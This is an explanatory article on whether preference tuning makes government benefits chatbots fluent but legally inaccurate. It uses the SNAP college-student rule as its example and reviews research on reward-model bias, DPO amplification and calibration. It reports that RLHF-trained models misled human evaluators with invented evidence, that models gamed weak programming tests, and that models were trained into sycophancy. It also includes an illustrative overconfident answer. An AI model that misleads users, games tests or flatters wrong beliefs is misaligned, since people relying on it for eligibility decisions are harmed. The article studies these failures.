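# Do preference-tuned public service assistants trade legal accuracy for fluency?

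## Public service assistants, preference tuning and eligibility rules

A public service assistant is a chatbot that answers the public's questions about government rules and services, such as who can claim a benefit, how much tax is due or which form to send. Some governments run their own, and people also ask general chatbots such as ChatGPT the same questions. The newer assistants run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of text. Developers train these models partly on people's choices between answers, a step known as preference tuning. People may well choose an answer that sounds clear and sure over one that states every condition. If they do, preference tuning could make an assistant more pleasant to read but less reliable on the law.

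By late 2026 these assistants are a normal part of government. According to Washenko's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* (2026), the United States opened a chatbot at America.gov in September, and the administration wants the site to be the main portal for federal services. Britain had added GOV.UK Chat to its government app in May. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that Iceland's Askur deals with 90% of citizens' correspondence. It also reports that 27 of 36 member countries used AI in public services in 2025, up from 22 of 33 two years earlier. That count covers all kinds of AI, so it overstates the spread of chatbots, and it has no data for Germany or the United States. American states are also adopting AI. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* describes chatbots that answer eligibility questions about Medicaid,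 the health programme for people on low incomes, and funding in Florida's 2027 budget for an AI system to check eligibility for food assistance.

### From raw text to an agency's chatbot

A developer first pretrains the model on an enormous body of text, training it to predict each next word from the words before it. In the process, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of law, including law that legislatures have since changed. At this stage it can continue a text plausibly but does not dependably answer questions.

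The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model to imitate example answers that people have written or selected. Preference tuning follows. People choose the better of two answers to the same question, or sometimes a model trained to imitate their choices does so. The developer usually uses these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers, and then trains the assistant's model to produce answers that score higher.

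Preference tuning doesn't require the people comparing answers to know the law. They can tell which of two answers about food assistance reads better, but they would need to know or check the regulation to notice that the better-written one omits a rule about campus meal plans. Developers can bring some legal knowledge into the comparisons by hiring benefits lawyers to make them or by giving the legal text to the people who do. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the result, developers also train directly on correctness, without relying on human preferences.

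Agencies rarely do preference tuning themselves. The OECD finds that governments rely on commercial products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, or on models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Agencies therefore generally use models that someone else has tuned for general use. They then add retrieval, which searches official sources for relevant passages and gives them to the model to answer from, and write standing instructions about scope, length and tone.

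Those instructions make it harder to assign blame, because an agency may deliberately ask for a friendly, confident manner. In *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits*, the American non-profit Code for America recommends plain language and "warm, direct phrasing" for benefits chatbots, on the grounds that a bureaucratic tone puts people off. It also suggests that agencies start with templated replies and no generative AI. Templated replies can also leave out a condition, in which case preference tuning is not the cause.

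### The SNAP rule for college students

An eligibility rule is a legal rule that settles who may receive a benefit or service. It consists of conditions, which are facts that must hold for the rule to apply, and exceptions, which reverse the result for some people and may have exceptions of their own. The college student rule in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the American food-assistance scheme once known as food stamps, is a compact example of this structure. *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2024), a memo to state agencies from the Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency in charge, cites an estimate that 3.3 million students were eligible and that 67% of them reported receiving no benefits.

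The regulation makes anyone enrolled at least half-time in higher education ineligible unless one of eleven exemptions applies, according to the August 2026 text on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The underlying statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *7 U.S.C. § 2015*, also excludes these students unless they qualify for an exemption. Exemptions cover students who are under 18 or over 49, are physically or mentally unfit, care for a child under 6, are single parents studying full-time and caring for a child under 12, or were placed in college by certain job-training programmes. The two exemptions that come up most naturally in a question to a chatbot are for students who work for pay at least 20 hours a week and for those with a state or federally financed work-study job.

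Under the exemption for ordinary employment, each state can choose whether to average a student's hours over a month or a term, so a student who works 22 hours one week and 18 the next can be exempt in one state and barred in another. To qualify through work-study, a student must already have work-study approval when applying for SNAP and must expect to work during the term. The work-study exemption lapses over a break of a full month or longer unless the student keeps working in the programme.

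A student exempt from the student exclusion still faces the ordinary financial tests, which apply to the household, meaning the people who buy and prepare food together. The Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* describes the standard tests, which require gross monthly income of no more than 130% of the federal poverty level, net income after deductions of no more than 100%, and assets within a set limit. Under the Department of Agriculture's *SNAP* (2026), a memo covering October 2026 to September 2027, a person living alone outside Alaska and Hawaii may have up to $1,729 gross and $1,330 net a month, and $3,000 in assets.

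Working enough hours to be exempt from the student exclusion can put a student over the gross income limit. For example, a student who works 20 hours a week at $21 an hour qualifies for the exemption but earns about $1,800 a month, which is over the limit.

The income test also has an exception. A household that qualifies for certain services paid for from federal cash-welfare funds can count as having already met SNAP's income and asset limits. States use this route, known as broad-based categorical eligibility, to admit households with gross incomes of up to 200% of the poverty level, which would be $2,660 a month for one person. Forty-six states have adopted it, according to *SNAP's "Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility" Supports Working Families*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that defends the policy. The student earning $1,800 might therefore qualify, but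 a student without an exemption from the student exclusion remains ineligible even when the rest of the household qualifies this way.

In November 2026, the federal government proposed tightening this route, which could end food aid for more than 6 million people, according to CBS News' *New SNAP proposal would increase food insecurity for millions of Americans*. If the proposal becomes final, an answer that was correct in 2026 will be wrong for some people who receive it later.

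### One question, two answers

Suppose a student asks an assistant, "I'm 24, in college full-time, and I work about 20 hours a week at a café. Can I get SNAP?" Here is a short, confident answer, written for illustration.

> Yes, you can get SNAP. Full-time students qualify if they work 20 hours a week, and you do. You'll receive $306 a month, and you can apply today through your state's SNAP office.

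And here is a complete one.

> You might qualify for SNAP. It normally excludes students enrolled half-time or more, but it exempts those who do paid work for at least 20 hours a week. If your hours sometimes drop below 20, your state SNAP office can tell you whether it averages them. If they fall short, you may qualify for another exemption, such as work-study or caring for a young child. For someone living alone outside Alaska and Hawaii, the standard limits are $1,729 in monthly income before deductions, $1,330 after them, and $3,000 in assets, though most states relax at least one of these. If you buy and cook food with other people, their income usually counts too. You can't get SNAP if a meal plan provides most of your meals. Rules on immigration status, Social Security numbers and disqualifications also apply. Benefits for one person go up to $306 a month, depending on income. Your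 state office makes the decision.

The complete answer is several times as long, even with the rarer disqualifications summarized in one sentence. Many people would prefer the short answer. It has fluency, meaning the qualities that make an answer pleasant and easy to accept, such as clear wording, smooth structure, directness and a confident tone. But it lacks legal accuracy, which is agreement with the law as it applies to the person asking, including every condition and exception that could change the result. It is wrong in four ways.

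| Error | What it is | In the short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | The answer omits a fact that must hold for the rule to apply | No mention of income or asset limits |
| Dropped exception | The answer omits a provision that reverses the result for some people | No mention that a meal plan covering most meals rules a student out |
| Unwarranted certainty | The answer expresses more confidence than the law and the known facts support | "Yes, you can get SNAP", and "you do" for someone who works *about* 20 hours |
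| Added claim | The answer asserts something that the source does not support | "You'll receive $306 a month", when $306 is the maximum |

These errors can also lead eligible applicants to think they don't qualify. "No, full-time students can't get SNAP" is just as short and confident, and it omits all eleven exemptions. Millions of eligible students already go without SNAP, so this error may do more harm than wrongly telling students they qualify.

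Some of these faults make an answer false, and others leave it true but incomplete. "You'll receive $306 a month" guarantees an amount that the law does not, and it will be false for most people with a real wage. "Full-time students can qualify if they work 20 hours a week" is true, but it misleads readers affected by a provision it omits, and they have no way to tell. The opening "Yes" would be correct only by luck, if the student lives alone, earns $1,300 a month, never works under 20 hours, cooks at home and meets the remaining rules. A grader who checks only the verdict would then pass the answer.

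An omission is an error only if the missing provision could change the result for the person asking, given what they have said. For example, the regulation has a provision for children who live with a full-time student other than their parents, which an answer to a 24-year-old with no children can leave out. An assistant that recited the whole regulation would avoid such errors, but its answers would be of little use.

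### A causal chain and its rivals

The claim that preference tuning trades legal accuracy for fluency is a causal one, and it needs three things to be true together:

1. People who compare two answers tend to choose the short, sure one, even when the other states more of the law that matters.
2. Training on those choices makes a model give more answers of that kind than it gave before.
3. The model's answers agree with the law less often as a result.

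Each of these can be false while the others are true. People might like confident answers while developers correct for that by having experts choose between answers or by rewarding accuracy separately. Training might make answers shorter and more confident by cutting only padding. It might also raise legal accuracy, since people dislike answers they can see are wrong. An answer can also be fluent without being brief or overconfident. The complete answer above, for example, uses plain words and short sentences.

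There are also other ways to arrive at the short answer.

The official guidance may already be simplified. On its public page *Students*, the Food and Nutrition Service wrote that students attending "more than half-time" need an exemption, but the regulation and the next answer on the same page apply that requirement to students attending *at least* half-time. A student enrolled exactly half-time therefore gets a different result depending on which passage a search turns up. The page also lists work-study as an exemption without the conditions about approval and breaks between terms. A model that copied the page faithfully would omit those conditions, and preference tuning would not be the cause. Agencies routinely simplify rules in this way, a practice that the legal scholars Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky call simplexity.

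A model may also have every relevant provision in front of it and combine them incorrectly. This is easy to do with the student rule, because an exemption removes the student exclusion but not the income test, while categorical eligibility removes the income test but not the exclusion. SNAP also has a separate time limit for some adults, generally three months of benefits in three years for those who do not work 20 hours a week. The student exemption uses the same number of hours, but it is a different rule, and *Frequently Asked Questions About SNAP and Students*, from the American anti-poverty group CLASP, explains that students who qualify under the student rules are not subject to the time limit. A model that merges the two rules has a reasoning problem, regardless of its tone.

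Retrieval might also return outdated rules, such as last year's income limits or the looser student exemptions from the pandemic, which have been closed to new applicants since July 2023. The model would then base an otherwise good answer on those rules.

Finally, the question may lack facts that the answer depends on. The café worker has not mentioned a state, a household, a wage or a meal plan, and people often leave out such details. The British government's announcement of GOV.UK Chat, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, gives "What is Pension Credit and would I get it?" as a typical question. No assistant can answer the second half from those words alone. It can ask for the missing facts, give a conditional answer, or guess. This rival cause can combine with preference tuning, because people who dislike being asked for more details may reward the guess.

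An error in a deployed chatbot, observed on its own, could have any of these causes. Separating them requires a controlled comparison of the same model before and after preference tuning, using the same question, retrieved passages and instructions. If the earlier version's answer already omits the meal-plan rule, preference tuning did not remove it. If only the tuned version omits the rule, tuning is the likely cause.

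## How people's choices between answers become a training reward

In preference tuning, the fine-tuned model usually writes both answers that people compare. The record of each comparison holds the question, the chosen answer and the rejected one, but usually no reason for the choice. Someone might pick the short SNAP answer over the complete one because it is short, opens with "Yes", gives a firm $306 figure or encourages applying today, and the record looks the same in every case.

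### From choices to scores

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual way to build a reward model from these records. It often begins as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with an added layer that outputs the score as a single number. The Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison, connects the scores to people's choices:

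P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, people choose each answer half the time. If A scores 1 point higher, they choose it about 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula.

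Only the differences between the scores of answers to the same question matter. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a question changes neither the predicted choices nor the assistant that training aims for. A score of 4 is therefore high or low only compared with the scores of other answers to that question.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions fit the same set of choices, and that collecting more choices does not settle which one is right. If the confident answers in the data also tend to be the better ones, a reward model can learn to give higher scores for confidence itself and still predict the choices well.

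### From scores to a new model

The developer then trains the assistant's model to write answers that score higher, while charging it for moving away from its starting point. The quantity to maximize is:

average reward − β × drift

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures drift. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely an answer has become since the start, averaged over the answers the model now writes. The number β (beta) sets how strongly training penalizes drift. When β is small, the model can move a long way for a small gain in reward.

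The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and because a model trained to maximize reward without the penalty can end up repeating a few high-scoring answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of the theory, describes the extreme case, in which there is no penalty and the best strategy is to give the single highest-scoring answer every time.

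With the charge, the best possible model has an exact form:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(reward / β)

The usual approach to this target is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones likelier. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which has the same target but needs no separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula to solve for the reward of an answer, which equals β times the logarithm of how much likelier the answer has become, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that question. Since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, the shared term cancels, leaving a formula for people's choices that contains only the language model's own probabilities.

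The developer can therefore train the language model directly on the recorded pairs. Each step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with bigger steps for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. The people making the choices have as much influence as they did with a reward model, so any preference they have for confident answers still affects the training.

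### How a 60:40 preference can become 98:2

Suppose 60% of raters choose the short SNAP answer and 40% choose the complete one. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so under the Bradley-Terry formula the short answer's reward is higher by ln(1.5), or about 0.405. Suppose also that the model initially gives each answer half the time and that β is 0.1. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of the short answer by e^(0.405 / 0.1), which is 1.5 to the 10th power, or about 58, so the model now gives the short answer about 98% of the time.

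The penalty for drift does little to prevent this because the gain in reward is nearly three times as large. Going from giving the short answer half the time to giving it always would raise the average reward by about 0.20. The drift would be ln(2), or 0.69, so at β = 0.1 the penalty would be only 0.07. The best model therefore gives the short answer almost every time. If β were 1, it would give the short answer 60% of the time, matching the raters.

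*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the general rule that training raises the raters' shares to the power 1/β. It reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. In the paper's example, an 80:20 preference becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001% at β = 0.1. By the same rule, even a 52:48 preference would become more than 99.9% to less than 0.1% at β = 0.01.

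This amplification does not inherently favour short answers. If 60% of raters chose the complete answer, the model would, by the same arithmetic, give that answer 98% of the time. Amplification can also be useful because a strong pull towards the majority removes noise, as a vote does. Raters disagreed with one another 37% of the time in the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of that disagreement was probably noise.

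Training toward the majority's choice does harm when the minority knows something the majority doesn't. The 40% who chose the complete SNAP answer might include everyone who had heard of the meal-plan rule. The formula gives their choices the same weight as anyone else's, and training would then nearly eliminate the answer the informed raters preferred.

### What the calculation leaves out

The 50:50 start is the most artificial assumption, so the table shows how often the model would give the short answer at the optimum for different starting rates, with β = 0.1.

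| Raters who choose the short answer | Model starts at 10% short | Model starts at 50% short | Model starts at 90% short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1% | 12% | 55% |
| 55% | 45% | 88% | 99% |
| 60% | 87% | 98% | 99.8% |

In the top right cell, most raters prefer the complete answer, but the model still gives the short one more often than not because it favoured that answer so strongly at the start. Real starting points can be far more lopsided than 90:10. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) compared pairs of answers in Llama-2-7B, an openly available model, and found that the starting model usually gave nearly all of the probability to one answer. The probability of a long answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, so small differences multiply. If the short SNAP answer began at one chance in a thousand, the 58-fold boost would raise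 it to only about 5%. If it began as the favourite, the model would almost never give the complete answer.

A real model can also produce a vast number of other answers. One that states every condition in friendly, plain words might score higher than these two, and training would then favour it. That score is the reward model's estimate. Few raters are likely to have compared answers about SNAP, so the estimate is based mostly on comparisons on other subjects.

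The size of β means little on its own, because reward models use different scales. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Lamparth and colleagues explain that two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different assistants. Developers also stop training before reaching the optimum and often combine human preferences with other signals. The 98:2 result therefore shows how strongly the method can amplify a mild preference, but it does not predict how a deployed assistant will behave.

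### What people choose

The 60% in the example was invented. Evidence on what raters favour goes back to the first generation of chatbots. Those early studies are mainly of historical interest because their models are long out of date, although raters have probably changed less than the models have.

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of paid online workers marked ten kinds of errors in 900 texts, and a separate group rated their overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

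The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously, and checked a sample of the results themselves. The workers missed factual errors in both kinds of text, but missed more in the assertive ones. They also thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones. The researchers' check found fewer, apparently because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims.

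Ratings of assertiveness and quality rose together, with a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. This doesn't show that a confident tone earned the higher ratings, since better answers may sound more confident. The cautious instruction was also extreme. The model had to write as if it did not know the topic, and refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. The comparison of factual errors excludes these refusals. The finding about missed errors matters more for legal accuracy, because raters can't penalize a mistake they don't notice, and a firm tone could hide a mistake like "You'll receive $306 a month."

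Incidental features also affect choices. The French government runs a public site that collects people's choices between chatbot answers. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the project, warns that style and even response speed can sway the votes. It also cites research in which the early part of an answer disproportionately influenced the choice. An opening "Yes, you can get SNAP" may therefore influence the choice more than an exception near the end.

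Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for the same tendency in the choices themselves. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, they searched several public preference datasets for hedges, which are phrases that express uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but maybe". Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, people chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. They also chose plain texts 9% more often than texts that expressed emphatic certainty with phrases like "I'm 100% certain".

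So people had a slight bias against hedges and none in favour of emphasis. This bias is weaker than the 60:40 split in the example, but the arithmetic shows that even a weak preference can have a large effect. Zhou and colleagues also treated hedges as one group, without separating an empty "I'm not sure" from a useful "if your hours drop below 20".

### What reward models score highly

Zhou and colleagues also tested a reward model released by the open-source project OpenAssistant and trained on those same datasets. They gave it questions about capital cities with replies phrased in different ways. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies would mean that people choose the plain one more than 99% of the time, but the choices in the training data were far less one-sided.

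Part of the gap has an innocent explanation, since some answers, such as the name of a capital city, don't need a hedge. But other work also finds that reward models' preferences differ from those of the people they are supposed to imitate. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested pairs of answers that differed in one feature at a time and compared the reward models' scores with human choices. The mismatch was largest for vagueness and jargon, at more than 50%, and smallest for structured formatting, at about 15%. The reward models favoured vague answers more than people did.

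An answer can be vague without sounding unsure, so a reward model can penalize hedges and still favor vagueness. For example, "SNAP supports students in many different situations" contains no hedge and no conditions. A reward model with both biases could score it above a sentence that says exactly which students qualify and when.

Using a language model to make the comparisons doesn't avoid these problems. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews earlier findings that models acting as judges tend to favour longer answers, their own writing and text they can easily predict.

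The most thorough recent test, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), covers five reward models. Three are from the Skywork family, including the one then ranked first on RewardBench 2, a leading benchmark for reward models. Another is from the Allen Institute for AI, and the last is the older OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested.

The test used questions with known answers, from school mathematics to graduate-level subjects. The researchers wrote each answer in two ways, "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X", which gave four versions to score. A good reward model that can handle the question should put them in this order:

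1. The correct answer, stated plainly
2. The correct answer with the hedge
3. The wrong answer with the hedge
4. The wrong answer, stated plainly

All five reward models instead tended to score the plain wrong answer above the hedged wrong one, and often above the hedged correct one too. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy, the share of cases where the correct answer outscored the wrong one, by 22.6 percentage points on average. The loss was 9.4 points for the OpenAssistant model and between 22.6 and 30.6 for the four newer ones, so the problem persisted in newer models. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, the top-ranked Skywork model scored the hedged correct answer above the plain wrong one only 46% of the time.

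The reward model favored plain answers over hedged ones at almost the same rate whether or not it ranked the answers correctly. On MMLU questions that it ranked correctly, it scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time. On questions that it got wrong, where some doubt would have been appropriate, it did so 98.6% of the time.

These results suggest, but don't show, that a reward model would score the complete SNAP answer lower because it opens with "You might qualify". Fein and colleagues tested only phrases like "I'm not entirely sure", which express the speaker's doubt about a settled fact. The condition "if a meal plan provides most of your meals" also weakens a flat "yes", but it states part of the law. Stating the rules firmly and using "might" only for what depends on missing facts can also reduce the risk of a lower score.

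### Removing the bias against hedges

Fein and colleagues also found a way to repair a reward model without retraining it. Inside the model, each answer becomes a long list of numbers, which the final layer converts into a score. Such a list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the researchers looked for the direction in that space that corresponds to hedging:

1. They ran the reward model on many answers with the hedge and on the same answers without it.
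2. They averaged the internal representations of each group and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a direction p, scaled to length 1.
3. For any new answer with representation h, they subtracted the part of h that lies along p, replacing h with h − α(p·h)p, where α sets the strength and is normally 1.
4. The final layer then computed the score from what was left.

The average accuracy loss from hedging fell from 22.6 points to nearly zero. Across models, it ranged from 1.8 to −3.6 points, where a negative figure means the hedge slightly helped. The scores also began to reflect whether the reward model had ranked the answers correctly. On MMLU, the top-ranked model now favoured the plain version of the correct answer on 65% of the questions it ranked correctly, but only 34% of those it got wrong. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

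The repair also worked on wording other than the phrase the researchers built it from. They collected 257 cases on RewardBench 2 in which the repair changed which answer scored higher, and had another language model rate from 1 to 10 how much uncertainty each answer expressed. The newly favoured answers averaged 3.29 and the previously favoured ones 2.40.

This method does not work equally well for every reward model, however. In a related test, the researchers attached the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence to answers and measured how closely the label a reward model favoured correlated with whether the answer was correct. Removing the matching directions at full strength raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, probably because the removed part also carried information about which answers were right. A developer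 would have to tune the strength for each reward model.

The method failed to correct another bias that matters for eligibility questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models endorsed it between 24% and 63% of the time, even on questions they could otherwise answer. Removing a single direction could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right. The same error could occur when a student who doesn't qualify writes, "I work 20 hours, so I qualify, don't I?"

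Fein and colleagues did not train an assistant with the repaired scores for hedging, and their questions had answers that software could check. It is therefore still unknown whether the repair would make an assistant keep more legal conditions.

### Long answers, short answers and exceptions

Reward models also have trouble with length. Older ones tended to favour long answers, so developers curated training data to remove the preference. Fein and colleagues found that this correction sometimes went too far. For school mathematics problems, they took a correct solution of about 171 words, the same solution padded to about 477 words, and a wrong solution of about 184 words. They measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

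| Reward model | Correct and concise | Correct and padded | Correct and padded, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The older model did no better than chance when the solutions were similar in length, and seemed to do well only when the correct one was longer. The four newer models did worse when the correct solution was padded, so they more often favoured a concise wrong answer. The same repair as for hedging, but with a direction for length, brought the older model back to chance, which was its real level of ability on these problems. It also recovered some of the accuracy the newer models had lost.

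Across the varied answers in RewardBench 2, all five models tended to give longer answers higher scores, with correlations between length and score ranging from 0.27 for the top-ranked Skywork model to 0.61 for the OpenAssistant one. Some of this preference is legitimate, since a longer answer often contains more. The newer models penalized length when the extra words added nothing to a solution that was already correct.

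A bias towards length offers some protection to answers that list exceptions. An older reward model might score the complete SNAP answer above the short one, despite its hedges. But it would reward filler just as readily, including invented details, and an assistant trained with it could become wordy without mentioning the meal-plan rule. Preference tuning with such a reward model would more likely make answers long and confident, rather than short and confident as suspected.

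A bias against length is more directly dangerous. Stating an exception takes words, and a reward model that treats those words as padding would favour an answer that omits the exception. The short SNAP answer would then gain from both its brevity and its lack of hedges. It is uncertain whether newer reward models do treat exceptions as padding, because the padded solutions in the mathematics test repeated the same content, whereas an exception adds content that can change the result.

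Correcting for length can also worsen the bias towards confidence. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with the top-ranked Skywork reward model and a penalty for every word fragment in an answer. Average length fell from 204 fragments to 170, but accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, and the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence. The researchers suggest that the model dropped hedges because they take up words, and that the reward model scored the more confident answers higher. They did not test this explanation directly.

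## What preference tuning does to truthfulness and stated confidence

A biased reward model affects the public only if training with it changes what the assistant writes. Researchers test this by comparing a model's answers before and after training, and several published such comparisons in 2024. The models they tested are now far behind current assistants, so the effect sizes may not hold today, but the experiments show how to separate the effects of preference tuning from those of the supervised fine-tuning that comes before it.

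### Wrong answers that people accept

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model was right and how often people thought it was right. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common name for preference tuning with a reward model.

The researchers fine-tuned two small models, each on examples of its task, then trained them further by reinforcement learning. Llama-2-7B read a passage of about 5,000 word fragments, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote short programs.

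The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two chatbot answers. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this method because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

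Thirty-five experienced readers judged the reading answers, with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements, and neither knew whether an answer came from before or after the training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
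|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' correctness barely rose in any of the three. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the wrong answers themselves became more convincing. The evaluators' comments suggest this happened because the reading model, after training, picked out or invented supporting evidence and built consistent arguments for false conclusions.

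The Chatbot Arena result deserves the most weight because it came from ordinary preference data that nobody had designed to reward bad arguments. The programming reward, by contrast, encouraged programs that pass only easy tests. The evaluators might also have caught more errors with more time. Still, the comparison isolates the preference stage because the starting model was the same and had already been through supervised fine-tuning.

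However, these models stayed about as accurate as before while becoming more persuasive. That is a different failure from the suspected trade of accuracy for fluency, but a person who relies on a wrong answer is no better off.

### Confidence before and after tuning

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared the confidence that two publicly released models stated before and after preference tuning. The models answered common-sense multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 10 after each one. Their ratings covered much of the scale before tuning but were mostly near the top afterwards. This happened with both reinforcement learning and DPO, which trains directly on the recorded choices.

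High confidence is a fault only if the answers aren't correct often enough to justify it. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and a standard measure of it is expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 70 are correct, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points.

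Leng and colleagues then tuned two models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, and tested them on six sets of questions. Ordinary preference tuning generally improved accuracy but worsened calibration. An assistant tuned this way could be right more often but give people less warning when it is wrong.

The researchers traced the overconfidence to reward models that scored an answer higher when a high confidence rating followed it, even if the answer was bad. They tried two remedies. The first trains the reward model further on good and bad answers with high and low confidence ratings attached, so that it learns to score a good answer higher when the rating is high and a bad answer higher when the rating is low.

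The second leaves the reward model alone and changes the calculation. It removes the confidence rating, scores the bare answer, and then adjusts the score:

reward = r + 2 × (r − recent average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the answer alone, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above the recent average, full confidence adds a point and zero confidence subtracts one. The signs reverse for an answer one point below the average, so the model scores higher if it expresses doubt.

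Both remedies improved calibration over ordinary tuning without lowering accuracy overall. The first reduced Llama3-8B's calibration error on school mathematics by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points.

Neither remedy needs an answer key, which makes both easier to apply, but they use the reward model's scores as a substitute for the truth. If the reward model scores the short SNAP answer above the complete one, both methods will train the assistant to be confident in the short one. Training that scores confidence against known correct answers avoids this problem, but someone has to supply those answers.

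A more recent experiment used a much cruder reward and found a smaller effect. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained the openly available model Qwen3-8B to be sycophantic, that is, to agree with users even when they are wrong. The model earned a point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and lost one for contradicting it, with a bonus for confident wording. Sahoo used 1,000 exam questions to compare this model with the original and with a copy fine-tuned on correct trivia answers.

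Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. The calibration error was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for the trivia copy and 0.103 for the sycophantic model. The sycophantic model's error was not significantly different from the original's (p = 0.38) or the trivia copy's (p = 0.41). If the training had no effect on calibration, a gap at least as large as the one between the sycophantic and original models would appear by chance about 38% of the time.

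This doesn't rule out a modest effect, because the margins of error are several times the size of the difference. Sahoo suggests that the model, which had corrected the planted error in two of three sample prompts before training began, resisted the training. The experiment also measured confidence as the probability the model gave its chosen option, while Leng and colleagues used the confidence that models stated. A model could stop writing "I'm not sure" without any change in that probability.

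### Losses that start with supervised fine-tuning

Preference tuning can be blamed for damage that an earlier training stage caused. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested three Pythia models and Llama-7B at each stage of training. They first fine-tuned each model to imitate answers that people had chosen in a public preference dataset. They then trained two versions of each fine-tuned model, one with reinforcement learning and one with DPO.

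The truthfulness test was a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Accuracy fell by an average of 25% across the models and both methods. Supervised fine-tuning contributed most of the drop, which a comparison of only the first and last versions would not have shown.

But the result doesn't fully rule out an effect of human preferences. The fine-tuning examples were the ones people had preferred in comparisons, so any liking for confident answers could already have shaped them. The models were also weak even for their time, with at most 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

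A more recent dispute over friendly chatbots involves the same uncertainty about stages. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and used GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer tone while keeping their content. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the new replies.

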